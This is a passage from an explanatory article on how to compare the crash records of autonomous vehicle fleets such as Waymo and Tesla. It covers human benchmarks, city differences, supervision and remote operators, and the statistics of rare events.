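In the best case, x is 0 and L(A) is 1.35. The worst case is harder to set because crashes per mile have no natural maximum. It is easier to set for a model that declines questions, because an error rate cannot exceed 100%. If the company uses a ceiling of 20 crashes per million miles, which is four times B's snow rate, L(A) could be as high as 3.35. The range from 1.35 to 3.35 includes B's 2.30, so the company cannot rank the systems.

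The calculation still shows how badly A would have to drive in snow to be the worse choice. The two systems tie when x is 9.5, nearly twice B's rate. If track tests convinced the company that A would have no more than 8 crashes per million miles in snow, L(A) would be at most 2.15 and A would be the better choice.

The width of the range is the missing stratum's share of the mix multiplied by the gap between the ceiling and the floor. If only 2% of the miles were in snow, A would win even at the ceiling, at 1.87 against 2.06 for B. These figures treat the measured rates as exact, so real ranges would be wider. Someone who wants A to win can also choose a low ceiling, so the tie point, which doesn't need one, is the more useful number to publish.

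### Human drivers as a common comparator

If two systems never drive in the same conditions but each has a human benchmark, an analyst can divide each system's crash rate by the human rate in its own domain and compare the two ratios. Medical researchers use the same method to compare two drugs that were each tested against a placebo. As the earlier example of the day and night fleets showed, the comparison of ratios works only if a system's ratio would stay the same in the other system's domain.

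Waymo's research shows how much the benefit of automation can depend on conditions such as time of day. In a time-matched study of 127 million Waymo miles, Scanlon and colleagues found that human crash rates were highest between midnight and 4 am, at 2.0 to 4.8 times the overall average on weekdays and 2.7 to 6.2 times on weekends. According to Waymo, people drive 1.5% of their miles in those hours, while its fleet drives about four times that share of its own miles.

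Waymo estimates that its cars had 359 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had in matched conditions, and that 189 (53%) of the avoided crashes would have happened between 8 pm and 4 am. A fleet that ran the same software only in the daytime would probably prevent fewer crashes per mile.

However, those counts do not show that the ratio changes by hour. An 82% reduction implies that human drivers would have had about 438 injury crashes. If the reduction were 82% at every hour, about 230 of those crashes would have happened between 8 pm and 4 am, which is plausible for a fleet that works late. A larger reduction at night would also fit the totals, so an analyst needs the percentage reduction for each period to tell which is right.

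The overall reduction in serious injuries was 90%, but Scanlon and colleagues found a statistically significant difference only from midnight to 4 am and from 8 pm to midnight on weekdays. A company planning daytime deliveries could not count on a 90% reduction.

Differences between cities are a stronger test of the assumption, because Waymo operates the same service in all of them.

| City | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction, according to Waymo | Reduction in police-reportable crashes, according to IIHS |
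|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% | 35% |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% | not studied |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% | 4% increase |
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% | 76% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% | 71% |

If different companies had run the San Francisco and Los Angeles services, the San Francisco company would have had 10% of the human injury crash rate and the Los Angeles company 35%. An analyst using the common comparator would conclude that the San Francisco system was three and a half times as good, although its cars had only 22% fewer injury crashes per mile.

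The ratio also predicts crashes poorly. In the other four cities combined, Waymo's figures imply 73% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark. Applying that reduction to San Francisco's human rate predicts about 150 injury crashes over the 82.4 million miles driven there, but the published rate implies about 55. Assuming instead that Waymo's cars crash as often per mile in San Francisco as in the other cities predicts almost exactly that number. This assumption predicts better than the constant ratio in four of the five cities.

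Waymo's crash reductions differ between cities because the human benchmark, which also reflects police reporting and how people drive, varies more than threefold, while Waymo's own rate varies less than twofold. For airbag crashes, which depend less on how police record injuries, the reductions are closer together, from 77% in Phoenix to 92% in Atlanta. The results also depend on which crashes are counted and which benchmark is used. San Francisco has the largest reduction in Waymo's figures, but IIHS found a much smaller reduction there than in Phoenix or Los Angeles.

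The mix of crash types in a place also affects the ratio. Waymo reports 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer front-to-rear injury crashes. Front-to-rear crashes make up about a sixth of the injury crashes in its human benchmark, but roughly half of police-reported freeway crashes. If they made up half of the benchmark's injury crashes, and the reduction for each type stayed the same, Waymo's overall reduction would fall from about 83% to 69%.

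*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types for driverless cars and human drivers. This comparison does not require mileage, so it can include every company that reports under the federal order. It can suggest where a system is relatively strong, but ranking systems by crash rate would require mileage.

### Testing both systems on the same scenarios

Simulators and test tracks can create the overlap that the roads lack. An engineer can put both systems in front of the same braking lorry or the same child running out from behind a parked car, including in conditions that one system's developer avoids. The results become a crash rate only when combined with how often each scenario occurs:

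crashes per mile = Σ (scenarios of type k per mile × chance of a crash in scenario k)

If the child runs out 5 times per million miles, and A hits the child in 2% of tests and B in 4%, this scenario contributes 0.1 crashes per million miles for A and 0.2 for B. The comparison assumes that the simulator is realistic, the list of scenarios is reasonably complete, and both systems would meet each scenario equally often.

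The last assumption can fail because a careful driver avoids some emergencies. In *A Finite-Sampling, Operational Domain Specific, and Provably Unbiased … Safety Metric*, Weng, Capito and colleagues (2021) tested two versions of a simple car-following program. The first can brake at 9 metres per second squared but aims for a gap of only 0.1 seconds plus half a metre behind the car in front. The second brakes at no more than 2 metres per second squared but aims for a gap of 4 seconds plus 4 metres. At 25 metres per second, those gaps are about 3 metres and 104 metres.

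A test that starts both cars 20 metres behind a braking vehicle would favour the first version, but the second would seldom be that close in ordinary traffic. Weng and colleagues therefore tested both versions in 48 standard emergency-braking scenarios and in a day of simulated traffic with 20 cars for each version.

One objection to judging safety by mileage alone is that it ignores what a car encountered along the way. If a car drives one mile from the Empire State Building to Times Square without a crash, a standard calculation gives an upper limit of 0.9 deaths per mile at 90% confidence, whether the car made the trip at 6 pm or at 3 am on empty streets.

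Their own metric measures both where a car is safe and how safe it is there. It treats each recorded moment as a point in a space whose dimensions are quantities such as the cars' speeds and the gap between them. It discards the moments that can lead to a recorded crash and draws a boundary around the rest. The analyst then counts how many recorded steps in a row, N, stay inside the boundary. With confidence 1 − β, the chance that a step leaves the safe region is at most

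ε = 1 − β^(1/N)

After 1,000 such steps, ε is about 0.3% at 95% confidence. Weng and colleagues average this limit over random orderings of the data and also measure how much of the space the safe region covers and how densely the data fill it. In their view, an analyst should call one car safer than another only if it does better on all of these measures. A car with a tiny ε in a small region may just have a narrow domain.

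The metric assumes the recorded moments are a fair sample of normal traffic. The researchers applied it to public data from Waymo's cars but did not know how the data had been selected, so they warned that the results might not reflect the cars' actual safety.

Researchers can also take scenarios from real crashes. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its software in simulation. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Researchers could test another company's software on the same reconstructions. But the reconstructions include only crashes that human drivers had, so these tests would miss a mistake that no human driver makes.

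### Learning from staged expansion

When a company expands its service area in stages, each stage adds real miles in conditions where the company had none. An analyst can use the early stages to forecast the next, then check the forecast against the new miles. The forecast depends on the new area resembling the old ones in the ways that matter, or on the analyst being able to adjust for the differences.

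Waymo's safety advantage over human drivers appears to have lasted as it expanded. Kusano et al. (2023) reported 80% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark after 7.14 million driverless miles in three cities. By June 2026, the fleet had driven 271 million miles in five areas, and the reduction was 82%. But the benchmark had risen from 2.80 to 3.77 crashes per million miles, partly because Waymo had started adjusting it for where its cars drive. Against the old benchmark, the reduction would be 76%.

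Companies also do not expand in random order. They usually begin with easier conditions and can delay a launch if testing goes badly, so the places they have entered may not represent the places they have avoided. They also update the software as they expand. If the crash rate changes after a fleet enters a new city with a new software version, an analyst cannot easily tell whether the city or the software caused the change. Scanlon and colleagues recommend adjusting the human baseline as the domain changes when comparing versions, but note that a version may never accumulate enough miles for a separate analysis.

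### Weighting records by the similarity of cities

Insurers have to quote a price before a fleet arrives in a new city, when it has no record there. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) proposes forecasting the crash rate from the fleet's existing cities, giving more weight to those that resemble the new one.

The method builds on *credibility*, the insurance industry's standard way of combining a small record with a larger one:

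estimate = Z × own rate + (1 − Z) × average rate

Z = w ÷ (w + K)

Here w is the city's exposure. K is larger when rates vary more within a city and smaller when the underlying rates differ more between cities. In Jang's data, Phoenix has 2.90 crashes per million miles, the average across cities is 5.59 and Z is 0.455, so the estimate for Phoenix is 4.37. A new city has no exposure, so Z is 0 and the estimate is the average of the existing cities, even if the new city is very different from them.

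To measure resemblance, Jang divides seven American cities into 5,239 hexagons about 460 metres across and describes each by its roads, junctions, population, land use and past crashes. A small neural network learns to place hexagons with similar human crash frequencies close together. Averaging the hexagons gives each city a position, and the distance d between two positions becomes a similarity score:

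S = exp(−d² ÷ 2ℓ²)

The score is 1 for identical cities and falls towards 0 as cities become less alike. Jang sets ℓ so that the median pair scores 0.5. Boston scores 0.87 with San Francisco, while Denver scores 0.76 with Austin and 0.74 with Phoenix. The model relies most on data from similar cities, and its forecast range is wider when no city is similar. It also accounts for road types, weather, night driving and software version.

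The crash data cover 648 Waymo crashes in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin between June 2025 and April 2026. Jang uses Waymo's published milestones to estimate that its cars drove about 116 million miles in that period, then divides those miles among the cities according to their shares of total miles driven up to December 2025. This probably distorts the cities' crash rates. Waymo's totals imply that Austin accounted for about 11% of the four cities' new miles in the first half of 2026 and Phoenix for about 26%. Jang assigns 6.3% to Austin and 40.2% to Phoenix, which would make Austin look more dangerous than it is and Phoenix safer.

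| New city | Most similar existing city | Forecast crashes per million miles | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miami | San Francisco | 0.68 | 0.05 to 11.3 |
| Boston | San Francisco | 1.18 | 0.14 to 8.3 |
| Denver | Austin | 0.98 | 0.20 to 3.9 |

These forecasts are implausibly low. The existing cities' rates run from 2.90 to 10.15, so a forecast built from them should not be near 1. The forecasts are low apparently because Jang's formula for new cities omits the effect of the software version, which multiplies the rate by about six for the version involved in about 99% of the crashes. Including that effect would raise the forecasts to roughly 4 for Miami, 7 for Boston and 6 for Denver. An insurer using the published forecasts would treat 3 crashes in the first million miles as bad news, as in Jang's example, even though Waymo's average rate implies 5 or 6.

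Jang tested the method by leaving out each of the four existing cities in turn and forecasting it from the other three. A model with a single rate for all cities scored −133, where higher is better. A model that let cities differ but ignored their similarity scored −28, and the model with learned similarity scored −30. Letting cities differ therefore improved the forecasts greatly, but learned similarity did not improve them further. Four cities may be too few to reveal a benefit. In Jang's simulations, where the similarity scores were correct by design, it took about twelve cities to have an 80% chance of showing that those scores beat a simpler measure of distance.

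An insurer would also need different data, because the federal reports include crashes regardless of fault. Jang's data contain about 5.4 crashes per million miles, whereas an earlier study of Waymo's insurance found about 0.43 liability claims per million miles. Jang adds that similarity learned from human crashes may miss hazards specific to automated cars, such as trouble with construction zones or emergency vehicles.

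In principle, an insurer could use the method to compare two companies that have never operated in the same city, by forecasting both fleets' crash rates in Boston. But the upper end of Jang's interval for Boston is nearly 60 times the lower end, so the two forecasts would overlap unless the fleets' records were extremely different.

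## Separating the system from the people who supervise it

Crash records also differ in how much people helped the software. A supervised car's record reflects both the software and the driver, and even a driverless fleet's record reflects the work of its remote staff as well as the software.

### What a joint record measures

Suppose a car's software makes u errors per million miles that would end in a crash if nobody stepped in. The supervisor catches a share q of them but also causes e extra crashes per million miles, for instance by grabbing the wheel when the car was already avoiding something. Their joint crash rate is

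J = u × (1 − q) + e

System X makes 40 dangerous errors per million miles, and its drivers catch 95% of them. System Y makes only 10, but its drivers catch 70%. If the drivers cause no extra crashes, X has 2 crashes per million miles and Y has 3. Someone who will supervise the car about as well as its present drivers do should choose X, but a company that plans to remove the driver should choose Y, because its software makes a quarter as many dangerous errors.

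Calculating u from J requires knowing q. A joint rate of 2 could mean 4 dangerous errors per million miles if supervisors catch half of them, or 200 if they catch 99%. When Tesla first released mileage for its robotaxis, which then carried safety monitors, Electrek pointed out that there were no data on how often the monitors prevented crashes.

The share of errors that supervisors catch can also change as the software improves. If an update halves X's errors to 20 but its drivers become less attentive and catch 90% instead of 95%, the joint rate stays at 2. If they catch only 85%, it rises to 3 even though the software has improved. Supervision could even do net harm. If the software made 1 dangerous error per million miles, drivers might catch half of those errors but cause 1 crash over the same distance through needless takeovers. The joint rate would then be 1.5, compared with 1 for the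 software alone.

Crashes that happen despite a supervisor are still evidence of faults in the system. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system* describes 16 crashes of cars using software from Avride, a robotaxi developer. Every car had a monitor in the driver's seat. The regulator cited cars that changed lanes into other vehicles or failed to slow for stopped ones, and Avride later recalled the software in 223 vehicles. A record without crashes would have been weaker evidence in Avride's favour, because the monitors might have prevented crashes the software would have caused. The same is true of an AI agent whose actions a person approves.

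### Choosing the easier miles

Drivers of supervised cars also decide which miles the software drives. Koopman argues that owners probably use Tesla's software more on easy miles, and cites reports that it switches off in sun glare, which also makes driving harder for people. This *selective engagement* can make a system with no effect appear to have a large benefit.

Suppose that on one freeway people have 1 crash per million miles in easy moments and 5 in hard ones, such as merges and roadworks. Hard moments make up 20% of all miles. Drivers have the system on for half their miles, but only 5% of those miles are hard, compared with 35% of the miles they drive themselves. If the system and its driver perform exactly as the driver would alone, then

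rate with the system on = 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 5 = 1.2

rate with the system off = 0.65 × 1 + 0.35 × 5 = 2.4

The system appears to halve crashes, even though every mile was on the same road. Selection can also make a system look worse than it is. Koopman mentions anecdotal reports of drunk drivers relying on the software to get home, which would mean its crash record includes some unusually bad supervisors.

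Takeovers shortly before a crash also make it hard to separate the system's performance from the driver's. If a driver takes control ten seconds before a difficult junction and crashes there, the crash counts as manual under Tesla's five-second rule and as the system's under the federal order's 30-second rule. A longer window includes more crashes in situations that the software handed over, but also more crashes caused by the driver's own mistakes.

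### Trials, matched roads and replayed takeovers

Random assignment would remove the effect of drivers' choices. A manufacturer that updates software over the air could offer the feature to a random half of a group of willing owners. It would then compare the two halves' crash rates over all their miles, whether or not the system was on. In the freeway example, both halves would have 1.8 crashes per million miles, so the false benefit would disappear.

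If the system prevented a quarter of the crashes on the miles where drivers used it, the rate in the half with access would fall to 1.65. Dividing the difference of 0.15 by the share of miles with the system on, one half, gives 0.3 crashes prevented per million miles of use, which is correct because a quarter of 1.2 is 0.3. This method works only if access changes nothing else. The result would be misleading if owners drove farther because the trips were less tiring, or if they lost practice and drove worse by hand.

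Without a trial, an analyst can compare miles with the system on and off on the same stretch of road, at the same hour and in the same weather, preferably with the same drivers. Drivers can still choose when to use the system within the stretch, so the analyst can sort each pass by whether the system was on when the car entered. If a driver enters with the system on, takes over before a merge and crashes, the crash and the distance driven after the takeover both count as system-on. Matching reduces the bias from selective engagement but doesn't remove it, because drivers may have switched the system off before entering when they saw trouble ahead.

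Both designs measure the software together with its driver. Engineers can estimate how the software would perform alone by replaying each takeover in a simulator and letting the software keep driving. Suppose drivers took over 1,000 times in a million miles and had 2 crashes, both caused by the software. If the software crashes in 30 of the replays, it would have had about 32 crashes without the drivers.

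Such an estimate is sensitive to small errors because most takeovers are harmless. A simulator that wrongly predicted crashes in 2% of the other 970 takeovers would raise the estimate by 19, to 51. The simulator also has to predict how other road users would have reacted to something the car never did.

### Disengagement rates

California's disengagement reports counted takeovers without establishing what would have happened without them. For example, two companies might each test for 100,000 miles. The first tells its drivers to take over whenever they feel uneasy. They take over 100 times and prevent 2 crashes. The second tells its drivers to wait until they are sure they need to take over. They take over 20 times and prevent 5 crashes. The second company has one-fifth the disengagement rate, but its software made two and a half times as many dangerous errors.

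The rate depends on the drivers' instructions and on which takeovers a company considers reportable, as well as on the choice of test routes, which Lin and colleagues criticised. Publishing the figures can also encourage bad practice, because a company can improve its ranking by keeping to familiar streets or by asking drivers to wait a little longer before taking over. The measure is more useful within one company, where a falling rate probably means that the software has improved if the drivers, routes and instructions stay the same. But once the company removes the driver, nobody on board can disengage the system, and the nearest equivalent to a disengagement is a request for remote help.

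### Tesla's robotaxis with monitors

Tesla started its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with about a dozen cars and a safety monitor in each. By mid-February 2026 it had reported 14 crashes, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). Journalists divided the crash counts by estimated mileage and concluded that the cars crashed three to nine times as often as human drivers.

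Electrek's *Tesla’s own Robotaxi data confirms crash rate 3x worse than humans* makes the first of these calculations. It divides about 500,000 miles by 9 crashes between July and November 2025 to get about one crash every 55,000 miles. By Electrek's figures, human drivers have one police-reported crash every 500,000 miles, so the Robotaxi rate is about nine times the human rate. Including an estimate of unreported crashes raises the human rate to one every 200,000 miles and lowers the multiple to below four.

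In *By Tesla’s own math, it reveals that its robotaxis are 4x worse*, Gioino (2026) calculated the crash rate from 14 crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles. Gioino found that this rate was four times Tesla's benchmark of one minor collision every 229,000 miles and eight times the police-reported figure. Gioino also put the fleet's mileage through November at 700,000, 40% more than Electrek's estimate for about the same date.

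The table applies these mileage estimates to six human benchmarks. Three come from research described earlier: the IIHS figure for Austin and the two corrections for unreported crashes that Scanlon and colleagues applied to American surface streets.

| Human benchmark | Miles per human crash | 9 crashes in 500,000 miles | 9 crashes in 700,000 miles | 14 crashes in 800,000 miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
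| Police-reported, as used in the press | 500,000 | 9.0 times | 6.4 times | 8.8 times |
| Police-reported, Austin (IIHS) | 287,000 | 5.2 times | 3.7 times | 5.0 times |
| Tesla's minor collisions | 229,000 | 4.1 times | 2.9 times | 4.0 times |
| Electrek's estimate with unreported crashes | 200,000 | 3.6 times | 2.6 times | 3.5 times |
| First correction for unreported crashes | 112,000 | 2.0 times | 1.4 times | 2.0 times |
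| Second correction for unreported crashes | 50,500 | 0.9 times | 0.6 times | 0.9 times |

Tesla's monitored robotaxis therefore crashed from nine times as often as people to about a third less often, depending on the benchmark and mileage used. The top row is the least fair to Tesla because it compares all of its federally reported crashes with police-reported human crashes, and it appears to mix counts of crashes with counts of crashed vehicles. The bottom row is probably too favorable to Tesla because the human estimate includes minor damage that companies no longer always have to report.

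Waymo's record shows the flaw in the top row. Electrek counted 1,267 Waymo crashes in the federal reports over 125 million driverless miles, or one every 98,600 miles. By the press's benchmark, Waymo would crash five times as often as people, but IIHS matched the events properly and found 68% fewer crashes. In the federal counts, Tesla still had roughly 1.6 to 1.8 times as many crashes per mile as Waymo by the lower mileage estimates, even though Tesla had monitors. However, Tesla's rate is based on very few crashes.

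Tesla withheld its written accounts of the crashes until May 2026. Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes* reproduces the accounts through March 2026. Every crash involved a Model Y with a monitor aboard. In Alvarez's *Tesla's Robotaxi crashes in Austin from July 2025 to March 2026* (2026), labels on the reports attribute 8 crashes to other road users, 7 to contact by the automated car and 2 to remote operators. In one crash from the first group, a pedicab clipped the mirror of a stopped car. In the second group, cars hit a metal chain, a trailer hitch, an electrical pole and a dog that had run into the road. Two of the 17 crashes caused minor injuries, and one of those two led to a hospital visit.

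Few people would call the police about a clipped mirror. If 22% of Tesla's first 14 crashes were reportable, as in the IIHS study, about 3 would remain. That is 3.9 per million miles, slightly above the human rate of 3.48 in Austin. The true share may well be higher, because Tesla filed its reports under the newer rules, which leave out some trivial crashes. This rough estimate is still more believable than a crash rate nine times the human rate.

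The estimate also still covers the software and monitor together. A monitor can do little when a truck hits a stopped car from behind, but could have prevented some of the seven contacts. The monitor may also have prevented other contacts, which therefore never entered the record.

### After the monitors left

Tesla began removing monitors from its robotaxis on January 22, 2026. Dow's *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles* (2026) reports that the monitors at first followed in a second car, so a robotaxi with an empty front seat could still be supervised. On September 3, Tesla also put its Cybercab into commercial service in Austin. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) notes that these cars have no permanently attached steering wheel or pedals, so a person on board could not take over in the usual way.

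Tesla's mileage without monitors grew quickly. Lambert (2026), in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*, reports that it reached 438,000 miles in Austin in the week to October 18. Waymo had averaged 406,000 miles a week there in the spring, though nationally it was still driving about seven times as far as Tesla.

*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of Tesla, has the fullest crash count. It lists 43 robotaxi crashes from July 2025 through September 2026, 19 with monitors and 24 without. The cars without monitors drove nearly 2 million miles in that time, so they crashed about 12 times per million miles. That is six times the human rate by the press's benchmark, but 39% below the human rate by the second correction for unreported crashes.

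The monitored cars had 17.5 crashes per million miles by Gioino's mileage estimate. Tesla had updated its software and entered new cities by the time its cars drove most of the driverless miles, and both counts are small, so this rate doesn't mean that monitors made the cars more dangerous.

Tesla's driverless crash rate per mile fell by about two-thirds in September, unless late reports add to that month's count. Its cars had 18 driverless crashes by the end of August, and the company announced its millionth driverless mile on September 3. They had 6 more crashes over nearly a million miles in September. Motorhead describes a surge in driverless crashes, with 9 in August and 6 in September after three months with 3 each, but mileage rose faster.

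Both Tesla and its critics have blurred the distinction between monitored and driverless records. In July, Tesla's AI chief cited more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents", as Compton (2026) reported in *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*. Dow replied that government documents listed at least 17 incidents. All 17 had happened with a monitor aboard, so none occurred during the unsupervised miles. By Motorhead's count, however, the driverless cars had already had at least six other crashes by then, so Tesla's claim holds only if none of those crashes counts as notable.

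Injury counts depend just as much on definitions. DoNews' *特斯拉发布无人驾驶网约车首份安全报告* (2026), a machine-written Chinese news brief, summarises Tesla's first robotaxi safety report as claiming no injuries in 3.1 million miles up to October 18. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* lists a September incident in Dallas as a minor injury with hospitalisation. The car drove over a pothole at about 29 mph, and a rider alleged that they had sought medical care. Tesla may have left the case out because it was only an allegation. Crash statistics for human drivers would probably not include a similar incident either.

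The Cybercab crash figures should also be separated by whether a person was supervising the car. *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) found that only four of the eight crashes involved driverless cars. The other four, in Austin, Lehi, Philadelphia and Tampa, involved human-supervised versions with steering wheels and pedals.

In December Tesla announced 10 million "autonomous miles". Kothari noted in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that it was unclear whether the total included supervised driving. To reach 10 million with driverless miles alone, the fleet would have had to drive about 900,000 miles a week from the start of October, but its best week up to mid-October was 558,000. Dividing the 24 driverless crashes by 10 million miles would give a rate of 2.4 per million, a fifth of the rate based only on the driverless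 miles in which they happened.

### Remote operators

People can still affect a system's record after the monitor is removed. SAE's J3016 distinguishes *remote assistance*, in which a person advises the automated system, from *remote driving*, in which a person steers, brakes and accelerates from elsewhere. *Tesla reveals two Robotaxi crashes involving teleoperators* (2026) reports that Tesla told lawmakers its remote operators may drive a car below 10 mph, for example to move it out of a bad position.

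Five of Tesla's reported crashes happened while a remote operator was driving. In the first two, in July 2025 and January 2026, a monitor was in the car. In one of these, the operator drove up a curb and into a metal fence at 8 mph, and in the other, the operator hit a construction barricade at 9 mph. Another car hit a tree stump in Houston in May 2026. Two more crashes happened in August, as Lambert reported in *Tesla remote operators keep crashing its ‘Robotaxis,’ data shows* (2026). A car in Dallas touched a parked SUV at 0.4 mph while squeezing past a concrete mixer, and one in Austin hit a dumpster at about 1 mph.

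Lambert adds that every remote takeover in Tesla's crash reports ended in a collision, but this is bound to be true because companies file these reports only about crashes. Five collisions would be a 10% failure rate if Tesla's operators had taken over 50 times, and 0.1% if they had taken over 5,000 times. Without the number of remote sessions, nobody can say whether the operators drive badly.

It is also unclear whether these five crashes should count against the software or the remote operators. In four of them, the car had stopped or could not proceed before the operator took control. Excluding the crashes would make software that gets stuck look safer than it is, but counting them as software errors would attribute the operator's steering to the software. Analysts can avoid both mistakes by listing remote-driving crashes separately, along with how often cars need rescuing. They also have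 to read the written accounts to find these crashes. According to Motorhead, Tesla reported the automated system as "verified engaged" in all five and did not mark a remote operator in the driver field in two.

Motorhead found no remote driving in more than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and Zoox, another robotaxi company. Waymo's crash record therefore seems free of this problem, but remote assistance may still have affected it. Advice about a blocked lane could prevent a crash or contribute to one, even if no one drives the car remotely.

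An estimate of a passenger's current risk should use a record that includes the help of remote staff, because that help is part of the service. Forecasts for a larger fleet also depend on how many staff there are per car. Tesla had about 1,300 robotaxis in early December, and Elon Musk's pay package includes a target of 1 million. If each operator looked after ten cars, the December fleet would need 130 operators and the target fleet would need 100,000. A company that reduced the number of operators per car as it grew could not assume its earlier crash rate would still apply.

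## How much data a comparison needs

An analyst who matches two fleets on roads, hours, crash definitions and human help may still be unable to rank them, because serious crashes are rare and small counts depend heavily on luck.

### The Poisson model

Statisticians usually describe counts of rare events with the *Poisson distribution*. It treats a fleet's driving as a long series of very short stretches, each with the same tiny chance of a crash, and assumes that a crash in one stretch does not affect the chance in any other. If the fleet's true rate is λ crashes per mile and it drives n miles, it will have λn crashes on average. The chance of exactly k crashes is

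P(k) = e^(−λn) × (λn)^k ÷ k!

Here e is about 2.718, and k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k (0! is 1). The typical spread around the average is the square root of the average. A fleet expected to have 100 crashes will usually have between 80 and 120, but a fleet expected to have 4 could easily have anywhere from 1 to 8.

The chance of a crash can vary from mile to mile. If a fleet crashes more often at night, its total still follows a Poisson distribution, with λ as the average rate for its mix of day and night driving. Clustered events are a bigger problem, because they make the real uncertainty larger than the Poisson formula implies. A faulty software update can cause several crashes in a week, and one collision can involve two of a company's cars. Teoh and colleagues found two such collisions between Cruise robotaxis in 2023. Deaths also cluster, because a single crash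 can kill several people.

### The rule of three

If a fleet drives n miles without a crash, the formula gives that record a probability of e^(−λn). By convention, an analyst looks for the highest rate at which a clean record would still have had a 5% chance. Setting e^(−λn) = 0.05 gives λn = 2.996, so the 95% upper bound on the rate is

λ ≈ 3 ÷ n

This is the *rule of three*. It also means that a fleet needs to travel three times the benchmark's average distance between events, without an event, to show that it beats the benchmark.

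Jäger, Krolo and Jäger (2025), in *Approach for a reliability proof of autonomous vehicles compared to human drivers*, did this calculation for San Francisco, where human ride-hail drivers had one crash every 15,414 miles. They doubled that distance because usually only one of the two drivers in a collision is mainly responsible. A driverless fleet would therefore have to drive about 92,000 miles without causing a crash, or 510,000 miles without causing one that carried a meaningful risk of injury. They could not set a distance for deaths because they had no matching human figures.

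Comparing death rates requires far more driving. It takes about 250 million miles without a death to show a rate below the 2024 American average of 1.20 road deaths per 100 million miles.

This argument about driving comes from *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research institute RAND. They used the 2013 rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and calculated that 275 million miles would be needed. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would have taken 12.5 years to drive that far. Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo, had 55 cars at the time and had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode since 2009. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release.

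Kalra and Paddock counted people killed, which Scanlon and colleagues criticise as a mismatch of units. In the data that Teoh and colleagues used, human drivers had 2.2 involvements in fatal crashes per 100 million miles on non-freeway roads. Using that rate would lower the requirement to about 136 million miles without a fatal crash.

### Where the mileage stands

Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It had reported more than 220 million through March (Waymo, 2026), so it added about 50 million in three months. RAND's imaginary test fleet would have needed more than two years to drive those 50 million miles. Waymo drove nearly all of its miles after opening to the public, so its record doesn't contradict Kalra and Paddock's conclusion about testing before release.

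Passing 250 million miles would show a death rate below 1.2 per 100 million miles only if nobody had died. Each death increases the distance needed to show this.

| Deaths on the record | 95% upper limit on the expected number | Miles needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 250 million |
| 1 | 4.7 | 395 million |
| 2 | 6.3 | 525 million |
| 3 | 7.8 | 646 million |
| 10 | 17.0 | 1.4 billion |

Waymo does not publish a separate rate for fatal crashes because, it says, it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result. Its figures imply 3 crashes with a serious injury or death, against about 58 for human drivers over the same distance, but do not show how many of the 3 were fatal. At 2.2 per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had about 6 fatal-crash involvements over that distance. Waymo's rate would be significantly lower only if at most one of its 3 crashes was fatal.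 This comparison is rough because the human rate comes from earlier years and a different mix of cities.

A good fleet can also fail the test by bad luck. A fleet with half the human death rate would average 1.5 deaths in 250 million miles and have only a 22% chance of having none. Statisticians call the chance of detecting a real difference the *power* of a test, and usually aim for at least 80%. With the 2024 death rate as the benchmark, a fleet with an 80% lower rate would need about 525 million miles to reach that power, and a fleet with half the rate would need about 1.6 billion.

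Smaller improvements take many more miles to confirm. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet 20% safer than human drivers would need about 11 billion miles for 80% power, and a fleet 5% safer would need 215 billion. Measuring a death rate to within 20% would take about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. They also suggest a weaker test, only of whether a fleet is no more than slightly worse than human drivers. If "slightly" means 20%, a fleet that is really 20% safer would need about 2.8 billion miles by their formula.

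Tesla's supervised software has covered distances of this order, but with drivers' help.

### Comparing two systems

To compare two fleets, an analyst can start from their total number of crashes. If both fleets have the same true rate, each crash is equally likely to have happened on any of the miles driven. The chance that a given crash belongs to fleet A is therefore A's share of the mileage:

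p = Mₐ ÷ (Mₐ + M_b)

The number of crashes in fleet A then follows the *binomial distribution*, like the number of heads in a series of coin tosses.

Suppose A has 10 crashes and B has 20 over equal distances. If the fleets were equally safe, this would be like tossing a fair coin 30 times, and the chance of a split at least this uneven in either direction would be about 0.10. This is the two-sided *p-value*. By the usual 0.05 standard, the difference is not significant, even though B's rate is double A's. The 95% confidence interval for A's rate runs from 79% below B's to 12% above it. With 20 crashes against 40, the p-value would fall to about 0.01.

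A p-value of 0.10 means only that luck could plausibly have produced the difference, not that the fleets are equally safe. When there are very few crashes, even a perfect record may not be enough to show that one fleet is safer. For example, zero crashes against five over equal distances gives a p-value of 0.06.

Comparing two fleets takes more data than comparing one fleet with human drivers, because both fleets' counts are uncertain. If human drivers would have had 20 crashes over A's distance, and that estimate is based on billions of miles, A's 10 crashes give a two-sided p-value of about 0.02. Waymo tested how many miles the human benchmark needs, using a fleet record of 34 airbag crashes in 71.1 million miles. Once the benchmark covered more than 100 million miles, adding more hardly changed the confidence interval.

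### Two crashes in Austin

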